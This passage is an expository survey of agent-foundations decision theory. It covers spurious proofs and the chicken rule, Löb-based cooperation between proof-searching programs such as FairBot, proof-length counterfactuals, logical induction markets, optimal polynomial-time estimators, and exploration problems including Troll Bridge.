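Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem and shows how it could affect an agent that gets its proofs from elsewhere. The agent checks each proof it receives and takes an action if the proof is valid and shows that the action is best. A separate program searches for a proof that the action worth 5 is at least as good as the one worth 10. Such a proof exists by the same use of Löb's theorem, so the agent verifies it and takes the action worth 5. Slepnev concluded that an agent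 can't rely on just any mathematical intuition module, even one that returns only valid arguments.

It could also happen by accident. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The genuine proof has to include the steps of that calculation and the spurious proof does not, so the spurious proof may be much shorter. A module that saves time by looking first at actions with short proofs, which is reasonable, would then find the wrong action. If the world instead pays 0 after the calculation, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof.

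### Acting against any proof of one's own action

Spurious proofs work by ruling an action out, so one repair is to make sure that no proof can do that. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to these discussions, put the rule this way in 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It became known as the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into an agent that follows three steps:

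1. If it is provable that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility that provably follows from taking it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

In step 2, the agent gives up if it finds no utility for some action. The agent also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. The oracle lets the agent check whether a proof of any length exists, so nobody has to choose a maximum length.

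The chicken rule breaks the argument about the $5 bill at its second step. Suppose again that P is provable, so that returning 10 provably leads to $0. It also provably leads to $10, because that follows directly from the world program. It can't lead to both, so the agent provably doesn't return 10. The rule then makes the agent return 10, which means the axioms have proved something false. If the axioms are sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true, P isn't provable. Each action then has exactly one provable utility, and the agent takes the $10.

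The agent gets this by making its action unpredictable to anyone who uses only the same axioms. The action is still determined, and a reasoner who also assumes that the axioms are sound can deduce it. Slepnev described the oracle as what prevents the formal system itself from doing so.

Another repair is to search the possible outcomes in a fixed order. Soares and Fallenstein's agent goes from best to worst, checks whether any of its actions provably leads to each outcome, and takes the first action that does. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, it starts with a payoff of 3. Neither action provably gives 3, since the copies can't make different choices. It then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

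Soares and Fallenstein take the explanation of why this works from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose it were provable that the agent doesn't take action *a*. By explosion, *a* would then provably lead to the best outcome on the list. The agent considers that outcome first, so it would take either *a* or another action that provably leads to it. Taking *a* would contradict the proof, so the agent takes the other action and gets the best outcome. If no action is provably ruled out, the agent's proofs don't rely on explosion and are genuine.

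The argument applies only when the program being evaluated is the one doing the search. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the search is asked for the best action available to a program that always returns Low. The search can easily prove that this program doesn't return Med, so by explosion it can also prove that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search looks at Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent at all. If it isn't, asking for its best action is meaningless. The question is meaningful for a program that merely resembles the agent, however, and the ordered search doesn't answer it reliably.

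Later work on modal agents uses the same ideas. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about itself and its situation are provable, so researchers can write the agent as a formula in provability logic, where □ means "it is provable that". When they call such an agent optimal, they mean that it gets the best outcome that is *provably* attainable from its axioms. Optimality in this sense assumes that the axioms are sound, that an oracle can settle what is provable, and that the world responds to the agent's action and not to how the agent reached it. In the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post, one participant thought there was a good enough account of "fair" problems, where the consequences of each action are easy to prove, but not of slightly unfair ones, such as a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs.

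An agent can give a provably best reply and still earn little. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to at most 10, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent simulates him, sees the 9 and writes 1.

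### Cooperation between different programs

Löb's theorem also lets programs with different source code cooperate. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code. A program could cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of it would cooperate, but Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make them defect.

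Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that search for proofs about each other instead of comparing code. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This argument is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. The two programs can be written in different languages and search for proofs in different ways, as long as each follows the rule and can prove that the other does.

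In an appendix, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats two FairBots playing each other as an equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by submitting a different program. With the payoffs in the earlier table, a player facing FairBot gets 2 if its program provably cooperates. If its program defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the player gets only 1, and no program can get 3 against FairBot.

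The other program needn't use proofs. Suppose it cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise runs FairBot and copies its output. If there is a proof that this program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and so the program is certain to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) deals with such pairings.

FairBot as defined needs an oracle, because it has to know that no proof exists before it defects. Critch removed this requirement by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. His agents search only for proofs up to a certain length, so real computers could in principle run them, and they still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

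So deduction alone can correctly link the outputs of two different programs, which functional decision theory couldn't do because it requires both to implement the same function. But the link depends on how each program uses its proofs. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects will both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If it is provable that both defect, then each finds the proof and defects, so by Löb's theorem they do both defect.

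FairBot predicts what the other program will do and follows a fixed rule, so it also never supposes an output of its own. If the other program always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 2, although it could have got 3 by defecting. To notice this, it would have to work out what the other program would do if FairBot defected, which means reasoning from an output that FairBot doesn't produce.

An agent that does compare its own outputs may do badly with FairBot. Under the chicken rule, no proof from the agent's axioms can rule out any of its actions, so none can show that it cooperates. A FairBot that uses the same axioms therefore finds no proof of cooperation and defects, though one with stronger axioms might find a proof.

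### Shorter proofs as a sign of genuine consequences

The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs, but it doesn't explain how they differ from genuine ones. One idea is that a genuine consequence has a short proof because it follows directly from the assumption, while a spurious one is derived by first proving the assumption false. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed rejecting "if P then Q" whenever there is a shorter proof that P is false or that Q is true. A reply said that researchers had already considered this, and that tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer could lead an agent using such a criterion into traps like the one with the $5 bill.

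At a 2015 Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant proposed a simpler test: if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not-B", then B would really happen if A were true. He deliberately left "much shorter" vague. Participants called the idea the trolljecture because it looked obviously wrong but they couldn't find a good counterexample.

Slepnev's example with the long calculation is not a real counterexample, even though its spurious proof can be much shorter than the honest one. A short proof also shows which action the agent takes, so anything, including the honest consequence, follows quickly from the assumption that it takes the other action. Both implications therefore have short proofs, and the test is inconclusive. A real counterexample needs an agent whose action is hard to prove.

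*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (Sam Eisenstat, 2015) gives a counterexample that uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which nearly all mathematicians believe to be consistent. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since the axioms can't be used to prove their own consistency, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

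Intuitively, action 1 would have paid 10. Yet "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" is provable. In a slightly simplified form, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent, because that is the only way for action 1 to pay anything else.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so it is provable that action 1 pays 10.
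3. It is also provable that the agent takes action 1, since one can check that the search succeeds.
4. So it is provable that the agent gets 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

The opposite statement, that the agent doesn't get 0 if it takes action 1, has no proof. Garrabrant's test therefore implies that the agent would have gotten 0 if it had taken action 1. It also implies that Peano arithmetic would have been inconsistent in that case.

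The example still works when both the right and wrong consequences have proofs. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, the argument that action 1 yields 0 still holds, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. One can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent to the end, seeing that it takes action 2, and applying the principle of explosion to the assumption that it takes action 1. But any such proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. For large n, the wrong consequence therefore has a much shorter proof than the right one.

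The test requires certainty that action 1 yields 0. A defender could say that someone who reasons only from Peano arithmetic isn't entitled to assume that it is consistent, but that would only be a reason to be unsure whether the action yields 10 or 0. Eisenstat likewise says that even people with weak intuitions about this case should find the certainty surprising.

He traces the problem to step 2, which reasons backward from the agent's action to the success of the search that caused it. This is a good inference for someone who *learns* that the agent took action 1, but Pearl's surgery would block it for someone who asks what would happen *if* the agent took that action. Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent of surgery for logic, and Yudkowsky's case for a separate theory of dependence is based on the same lack. The backward inference also misleads agents that use probabilities, in a problem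 called Troll Bridge.

Researchers kept working on proof length for a time. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* replaced the simple comparison with a measure of distance between statements, but according to a note added later at the top, this version also fails, again because of a counterexample from Eisenstat. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction and uses a generalized kind of probability to give definite answers about impossible worlds. Those answers can still be wrong, as the answer for action 1 was.

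## What logical induction says about the outputs of other programs

An agent that relies on proofs learns nothing about another program until it finds a proof about it. Many predictors and opponents take too long to run and are too complicated to analyse, so the agent has to choose while it is still unsure what they output. A general theory of logical uncertainty should give it probabilities for those outputs. To make decisions, the agent also needs probabilities for combinations of outputs, such as "both programs cooperate". It needs them to work out p, the probability that the other program cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q, the same probability given that the agent defects.

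### Probabilities for mathematical sentences

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman formally defined *coherence*, the full agreement with logic that only a logically omniscient reasoner achieves. Later researchers looked for procedures that approach coherence as they run, and Abram Demski found a computable one in 2012. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a distribution that also becomes certain of a true generalisation as it takes in more of its instances, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no computer can approximate it. Paul Christiano proposed a repair of the same kind as Hacking's.

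Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function both gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and correctly adds the probabilities of incompatible sentences. If one existed, a computer could go through the sentences one by one, accepting each sentence or its negation while keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above zero. This would produce a complete and consistent set of sentences that includes all the theorems, which no computer can do, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Some functions of this kind are limit-computable, as some reflective oracles are, but Mercier and colleagues consider that useless for finite beings, who could never tell whether the current approximation was too high or too low.

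Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. It doesn't ensure sensible probabilities before a program finishes running, which is when an agent needs them. Suppose a program can't return both 0 and 1 on input 7. A procedure could give each output a probability of 100% until the program finishes, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit.

### A market that no efficient trader can beat

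*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for a reasoner's probabilities while it is still reasoning. It models the reasoner as a market that posts a price for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), serves as the reasoner's probability for φ. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.

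A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day, and it must write the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, the usual definition of efficient computation. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem prover has listed the sentence, the trader makes a sure 50 cents every day. There is no limit to what it can gain, and it has risked only what it spent before the sentence was listed.

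Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorem prover's list so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Traders can also profit from a relation between two sentences even if neither is ever proven. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. If the theorem prover then lists "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making mistakes of this kind. The correlation between two programs is also a relation between sentences, so this applies to it too.

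Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. In outline, their algorithm combines the trades of all efficient traders on a list into those of one "supertrader", including more traders each day. It then looks for prices at which the supertrader would make no trades. This is difficult because the trades and prices depend on each other. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or more. The algorithm therefore allows only strategies that vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

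### What the prices reveal about programs

A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is *efficiently listable* if a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The statements "program A outputs 1 on input n" form such a sequence even if running A on n would take centuries, because writing each statement takes very little time.

If every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and its running time grows so fast that by day n the theorem prover is nowhere near finishing input n. For each n, running the program would still prove the claim "it returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n". The market therefore comes to give these claims high prices long before anyone can check them. If it didn't, the price would repeatedly fall below, say, 95 cents, and a trader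 could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

If a program must return 0, 1 or 2, the prices of "it returns 0", "it returns 1" and "it returns 2" come to add up to about $1, because otherwise a trader could buy or sell all three together for a sure profit. This doesn't determine which output the program returns. If the outputs of a sequence of such programs look random, each price tends to the frequency of that output. A sequence looks random if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence in which the sentences are true more or less often than in the whole. For instance, if nobody can efficiently predict extremely late digits of π, the price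 of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents until the theorem prover proves or disproves it.

The prices are also calibrated in the long run. About 80% of the sentences priced at about 80 cents are true, provided that this frequency converges.

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own prices, and these become accurate over time. This matters when the other program chooses by consulting a copy of the same market. Suppose the program cooperates exactly when the market's price for its cooperation is below 50 cents. The statement that it cooperates is then a statement about that statement's own price. Continuity keeps the price close to 50 cents, which avoids a contradiction, but the market can't predict this program better than chance.

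### Two programs that always agree

Let φₙ be the statement that program A outputs 1 on input n, and let ψₙ be the same statement about program B. Suppose that φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n. Both sequences can be listed efficiently.

Since the two are equivalent, "φₙ and not ψₙ" is disprovable for every n. The result about sequences of theorems has a counterpart for disprovable sentences, whose prices tend to 0:

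Pₙ(φₙ and not ψₙ) → 0

If φₙ is true, then exactly one of "φₙ and ψₙ" and "φₙ and not ψₙ" is true. If φₙ is false, both are false. This relation holds for every n, so the prices come to respect it:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Pₙ(φₙ and ψₙ) − Pₙ(φₙ and not ψₙ) → 0

It follows that the gap between the first two prices, dₙ = Pₙ(φₙ) − Pₙ(φₙ and ψₙ), also tends to 0. The conditional probability is the usual ratio,

Pₙ(ψₙ | φₙ) = Pₙ(φₙ and ψₙ) / Pₙ(φₙ) = 1 − dₙ / Pₙ(φₙ)

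except that Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1, since early prices can be so incoherent that the ratio exceeds 1. If Pₙ(φₙ) stays above some fixed positive number c, the last fraction is at most dₙ/c, which tends to 0. The probability that B outputs 1 given that A does therefore tends to 1.

The proviso about c is essential. If the gap has shrunk to 0.001, the conditional probability is 0.998 when Pₙ(φₙ) is 0.5, but only 0.5 when Pₙ(φₙ) is 0.002. If Pₙ(φₙ) shrinks as fast as the gap does, the conditional probability may never improve. This is a real risk when A is the agent's own program and φₙ describes an action it hardly ever takes.

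The derivation works because the market prices the combination "φₙ and not ψₙ" as well as φₙ and ψₙ separately. This combination is the same kind of bet as the engineer's $100 ticket, which paid only if both of two possible products appeared. Equal prices for φₙ and ψₙ wouldn't have been enough, because both could be 50 cents whether the programs were perfect copies or unrelated.

Suppose A is the agent, B is its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, and 1 stands for "cooperate". The derivation shows that p tends to 1. The same argument for "defect" shows that q tends to 0, provided that the market doesn't become nearly certain of either output. Then p − q eventually exceeds 1/2, so an agent that conditions on its own output, as in Wei Dai's later proposal, cooperates.

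This holds even for inputs on which A defects. The market's prices on day n don't yet reflect that defection, so the probability that B cooperates, conditional on A's cooperating, is high. An ordinary conditional probability can therefore give a sensible answer about a false supposition, as Dai's view requires.

The assumption of provable equivalence is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires a proof of agreement for each input separately, not a single proof that A and B always agree. If both programs finish on every input and always give the same answer, running them on an input proves that they agree on it. If the general claim that they always agree is true but unprovable, the market's price for it stays below $1 even in the limit, while its prices for agreement on successive inputs still tend to $1. B can also be written in another language or deliberately obscured, which was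 one of the obstacles to drawing a causal graph for functional decision theory.

The market can link MacAskill's two calculators in the same way. This link is only a correlation, as those who think dependence is more than inference will object, and nothing in the market distinguishes the correlations a decision should take into account from the rest.

### Two programs that usually agree

Suppose programs A and B agree on nine inputs out of ten. If the inputs where they disagree look random, the price of "A and B agree on input n" tends to 90 cents, but an agent needs more than that number to choose well.

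If A cooperates on half of all inputs and the disagreements are split evenly between A's two outputs, then both programs cooperate on 45% of inputs. So p is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, and q is 0.1. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. If instead A cooperates on only one input in ten and B never cooperates, they still agree on 90% of inputs, but p and q are both 0. The agent then expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

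The market's prices differ between these cases because "A and B both cooperate on input n" has its own price. If this sequence of sentences also looks random, its price tends to 45 cents in the first case and to zero in the second. An agent can then calculate p and q by division, again as long as neither of its own outputs becomes too improbable.

Disagreements may also follow a pattern. If the programs differ exactly on multiples of 10, then "A and B agree on input n" is disprovable when n is a multiple of 10 and provable otherwise, so its price tends to $0 in the first case and $1 in the second. The agent ends up cooperating with B on input 41 but not on input 40, where it expects B to do the opposite of what it does. The pattern may also depend on a third program that nobody has finished running. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that returns 0 whenever a helper program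 returns an error. The market comes to assign "returns 0" at least as high a probability as "the helper returns an error", so new information about the helper can change the probabilities for the main program's output.

If the disagreements neither look random nor follow a pattern that an efficient trader can find, what the market learns depends on how quickly past results come in. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's average error tends to zero on any efficiently chosen subsequence where a fast program can compute each answer before the next prediction is due. Suppose running A and B on input n takes about 2ⁿ steps. The answer for input 4 is then available by about day 16, and for input 16 by about day 65,536. The guarantee therefore covers a subsequence such as 2, 4, 16, 65,536, which includes only four of the first 65,536 inputs.

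Without such feedback, the market's record can look very poor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where whether a whole block is true or false depends on a very late digit of π. If each sentence states that two programs agree on a particular input, the programs might agree throughout one block and disagree throughout the next, which is ten times longer. The market's price for agreement tends to 50 cents on every input. This is the right price for anyone who can't compute the digit, but by the middle of a long block the market will have priced agreement at about 50 cents in a huge number of cases that all turn out the same way.

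If A has defected on every input so far, the record contains no case that tests p, so the market has the same problem as the two copies that never cooperate.

### How long the learning takes

All these results concern what happens as n grows. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but the theorems don't specify which day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could replace all of a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day with zeros and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from finitely many bad days. An agent that meets a predictor only once therefore gets no guarantee from the criterion about that day's prices.

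Matching the nth sentence to day n is not itself a limitation. Taking every second sentence of an efficiently listable sequence gives another such sequence, and so does taking every n²th sentence. The market therefore also comes to price two new sentences a day correctly, or to price sentence n² correctly by day n. The problem is that correct prices are guaranteed only eventually.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim that their algorithm behaves sensibly well before the theorems require it to, though it may. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say that the algorithm has poor convergence bounds, uses its resources inefficiently, and has no way of deciding what to think about. An agent that needs to know about one predictor therefore can't direct the market's computation towards it.

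Like markets, Solomonoff induction can have slow guarantees, even though it assumes unlimited time to calculate. It makes predictions from the Solomonoff prior, which Meulemans and colleagues use. When a program of length k generates a whole sequence of bits, the method's total error is at most about 0.7k plus a constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) deals with sequences in which a pattern fixes only some of the bits, for example when each even-numbered bit copies the one before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. This resembles learning that one program copies another whose own outputs are unpredictable. The predictor does learn the pattern, but the known bounds on how fast it does so are exponential in k, and whether polynomial bounds hold is unknown. The known guarantees for learning that one stream of outputs copies another are therefore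 much weaker than those for learning a single stream.

### Estimating answers over a distribution of problems

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, developed a different theory, with no market and no theorem prover. A friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers a bet at 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. Since this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the figure rises to about 22%, and the bet is worth taking. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.)

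In the general case, problems are drawn from a probability distribution, and each has a yes-or-no answer, counted as 1 or 0. An estimator is a polynomial-time algorithm that assigns each problem a number, and its error is the average squared difference between that number and the answer. It is optimal if no other such algorithm has a smaller error, except by an amount that becomes negligible as the problems get larger. Kosoy shows that, under suitable conditions, optimal estimates are calibrated and, much like probabilities, add for incompatible answers and multiply for suitably independent questions.

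A slightly weaker kind of optimal estimator exists for every such problem if the algorithm may use a short hint that depends on the size of the problem. But the hint is the best short program for the job, and the proof doesn't show how to find it. A more useful result applies when one can quickly generate sample problems together with roughly correct answers. For instance, multiplying two large primes produces a hard factoring problem with a known answer. The estimator runs every program up to a certain length on the samples and uses the one with the smallest error.

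For the two programs, the question is whether B outputs 1 on inputs drawn from a distribution and restricted to those on which A outputs 1. If A and B always agree, the constant answer "yes" makes no errors, so an optimal estimator can make only negligible ones. Kosoy proves that dividing the estimate for "both output 1" by the estimate for "A outputs 1" also gives an optimal estimator for this question, as long as A outputs 1 on a large enough share of inputs. The logical inductor needed a similar condition, but it applied to the market's price rather than to how often A outputs 1.

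The two theories also need different inputs. A logical inductor needs only a theorem prover, while an estimator needs a distribution of problems. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to specify the distribution of predictors and choices that its own case comes from, and a different distribution could give a different p and q. The benefit is that Kosoy's guarantee compares an algorithm with all other fast algorithms on problems of a given size, while a logical inductor's guarantee applies only after an unknown number of days. Neither theory guarantees anything about a single problem.

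### Conditioning on a sentence that is false

Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should, among other things, give sensible answers about impossible situations. They call their own algorithm's standing on this point "interesting but unclear".

A theorem about conditioning logical inductors does not help when the condition is a false statement about a program's output, because any conditional prices would then satisfy the logical induction criterion. The theorem says that conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added. Conditional beliefs therefore have all the good properties of unconditional ones. But if ψ says that a program returns 1 on a certain input, and it really returns 0, the enlarged set of axioms is inconsistent. Once the theorem prover's list makes this plain, no assignment of "true" and "false"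 agrees with the list. A trader's holdings then have no possible values that could rise, so no trader can exploit the market, whatever its prices are.

The derivation for A and B avoids this problem because it uses a new sentence each day, and the market prices each one before the theorem prover has proved or disproved it. A false φₙ therefore still has a substantial price at that point, and traders have been enforcing a relation between that price and the conditional probability all along. Once the market has learned that A returns 0 on input n, the criterion no longer determines what B would have returned if A had returned 1.

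## Conditioning on one's own output

Dai later proposed conditioning on the statement that the agent's code returns a given output. This works while the agent is unsure what it will do, but an agent that learns from experience also learns about its own behavior. If it has defected on every similar occasion, a good theory of logical uncertainty will assign cooperation a probability close to zero.

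Suppose q is near 0 and the agent assigns probability 0.0001 to cooperating with its copy. The probability that both cooperate can then be anything from 0 to 0.0001. If that probability is 0.00006, p is 0.6 and the agent should cooperate. If it is 0.00004, p is 0.4 and the agent should defect. The choice depends on a difference of 0.00002 in a belief that the agent never tests, because it keeps defecting.

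### Untaken actions are not observed

Scott Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that this is a major obstacle to basing a decision theory on logical inductors. He considered an agent that can take $5 or $10 and uses the market's prices to work out how much money to expect given each action. It takes the $5 if that looks better and otherwise takes the $10. With at least one logical inductor, the agent ends up taking the $5 every time instead of learning to take the $10.

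The construction uses conditional contracts, which are bets that are void if their condition is false. To bet on B given A at a price of 30 cents, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.3 shares of A. If A is false, shares of both are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses.

Garrabrant gives one trader most of the market's starting wealth. This trader bets that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. Other traders may know better, but they are too poor to move the price. The agent takes the $5, so the trader is right about that action, and the contracts about the $10 are void. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day. Traders who bet that taking the $10 would yield $10 don't gain anything either, so nobody exploits the market and it still counts as a logical inductor.

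Like an agent with a spurious proof, this one turns down the $10 because of a belief that only taking the $10 could refute.

Garrabrant showed that such a market exists, but did not show that a typical market behaves this way. A participant in the discussion noted that this case has a remedy. Anyone who reads the code can prove what each action pays, so a market that is consistent with elementary logic and gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved will lead the agent to the $10. The obstacle is more serious when the agent has to learn the payoffs because it can't prove them, as is usual with a complicated predictor or opponent. Someone else suggested subsidising traders who keep the price of every action above some minimum. That wouldn't be enough, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

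### Exploration

The obvious fix is to make the agent take every action occasionally. The agent can take an action whenever the market's price for it falls below some small number ε, which is similar to the chicken rule, or it can explore at random with probability ε. Either way, the contracts about the $10 settle, the misleading trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a small fraction of days.

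Some experiments are too dangerous to try even once. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski points out that if there were a button that destroyed the world, an agent that had to explore would eventually press it.

Exploration can also give misleading results. The agent may take an action because it looks best or because it is exploring, and the condition "my program outputs *a*" covers both cases. If the agent rarely takes *a* because it looks best, almost everything it knows about *a* comes from exploration.

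Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma every day against a program of similar ability that tries to imitate it. The agent cooperates on 99% of days and explores by defecting on the rest. The opponent can learn these frequencies but can't tell on which days the agent will explore, so suppose it cooperates 99% of the time, independently of the agent's choice that day. Then p and q are both 0.99, and with the payoffs in the earlier table the agent expects

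cooperate: 2 × 0.99 = 1.98

defect: 3 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 2.98

The agent therefore learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too. Once both defect on 99% of days, the agent gets about 1.02 by defecting, down from the 1.98 it used to get by cooperating. It still does not return to cooperating, because cooperating on any given day would get it only 0.02.

These conditional probabilities are all correct, since defecting on any given day does earn the agent 1 more. But the agent has only learned what happens when it defects *unexpectedly*, which may differ from the result of running a program that usually defects.

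In Garrabrant's own example, which has no opponent, the agent takes either $5 or $10 and also gets a bonus of $100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. If it took the $5 on 99% of days, it would get $104 on those days and $109 on the days when it explored, so it would learn to take the $10. Once it takes the $10 on 99% of days, it gets only $11 on those days.

An environment that can detect exploration causes the opposite problem. Suppose a bridge is safe for an agent that crosses because it expects to do well, but collapses under an agent that is exploring. The reward is 10 for a safe crossing and −10 for a collapse. An agent that starts out pessimistic crosses only to explore, gets −10 every time, and never learns that it could cross safely. An agent that starts out optimistic gets 10 on almost every crossing and keeps crossing.

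In a discussion of such designs, one participant called exploration a hack. He thought a correct decision theory should rely only on the uncertainty an agent naturally has about its choice before it finishes thinking. Someone objected that nearly all algorithms for choosing between slot machines explore. He answered that exploring is sensible there because it provides information for later rounds, but that this doesn't justify acting randomly in a one-off choice just to make conditional probabilities well defined.

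### The derivation of Troll Bridge

The pessimistic agent at the bridge had unlucky starting beliefs. *Troll Bridge*, Demski's post on results by Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that refuses to cross regardless of its starting beliefs. This example is a more vivid form of Eisenstat's counterexample about proof length.

An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. If it wades, it gets 0. If it crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Otherwise, crossing gives +10. Slightly simplified, the agent's rule is to cross if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that crossing leads to +10, and to wade otherwise. Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

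1. Suppose that L is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing leads to +10.
3. So it is provable that crossing leads to −10 and also that it leads to +10. It is therefore provable that the agent doesn't cross.
4. It is also provable that the agent does cross, since anyone can check the proof that it found.
5. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
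6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if L is provable, then L is true. They use only the source code of the agent and the troll, so this conclusion is itself provable.
7. By Löb's theorem, L is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it wades through the stream. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, L is true only because the agent doesn't cross.

Demski objects, as with Eisenstat's earlier example, that this agent is certain crossing would end in disaster when it should be unsure, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't fault it for wading, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own axioms are consistent.

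A second version shows that probabilities don't solve the problem. This agent gives probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. If it gives crossing or wading probability 0, it takes that action, which is the chicken rule again. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

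Suppose again that L is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of L, so its expected utility given crossing is −10, if it is defined at all. Wading is worth 0, so the agent can't have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if L is provable, then it is true, so L is provable by Löb's theorem.

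The agent ought to be able to weigh this risk, but it doesn't, because it is certain that crossing would end badly. If it gave a 1% chance to crossing for the wrong reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. As it is, the agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit.

Demski says the same thing happens to a logical inductor that explores, if the troll also punishes exploration. The agent may cross for a long time, collecting +10 on each ordinary crossing, until it finds the proof and stops. He left out the derivation for this case. One sceptic asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth bet heavily in favour of crossing. The reply was that the proof would ruin that trader in a market where a statement's price jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves it.

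### What an uncertain agent would have to give up

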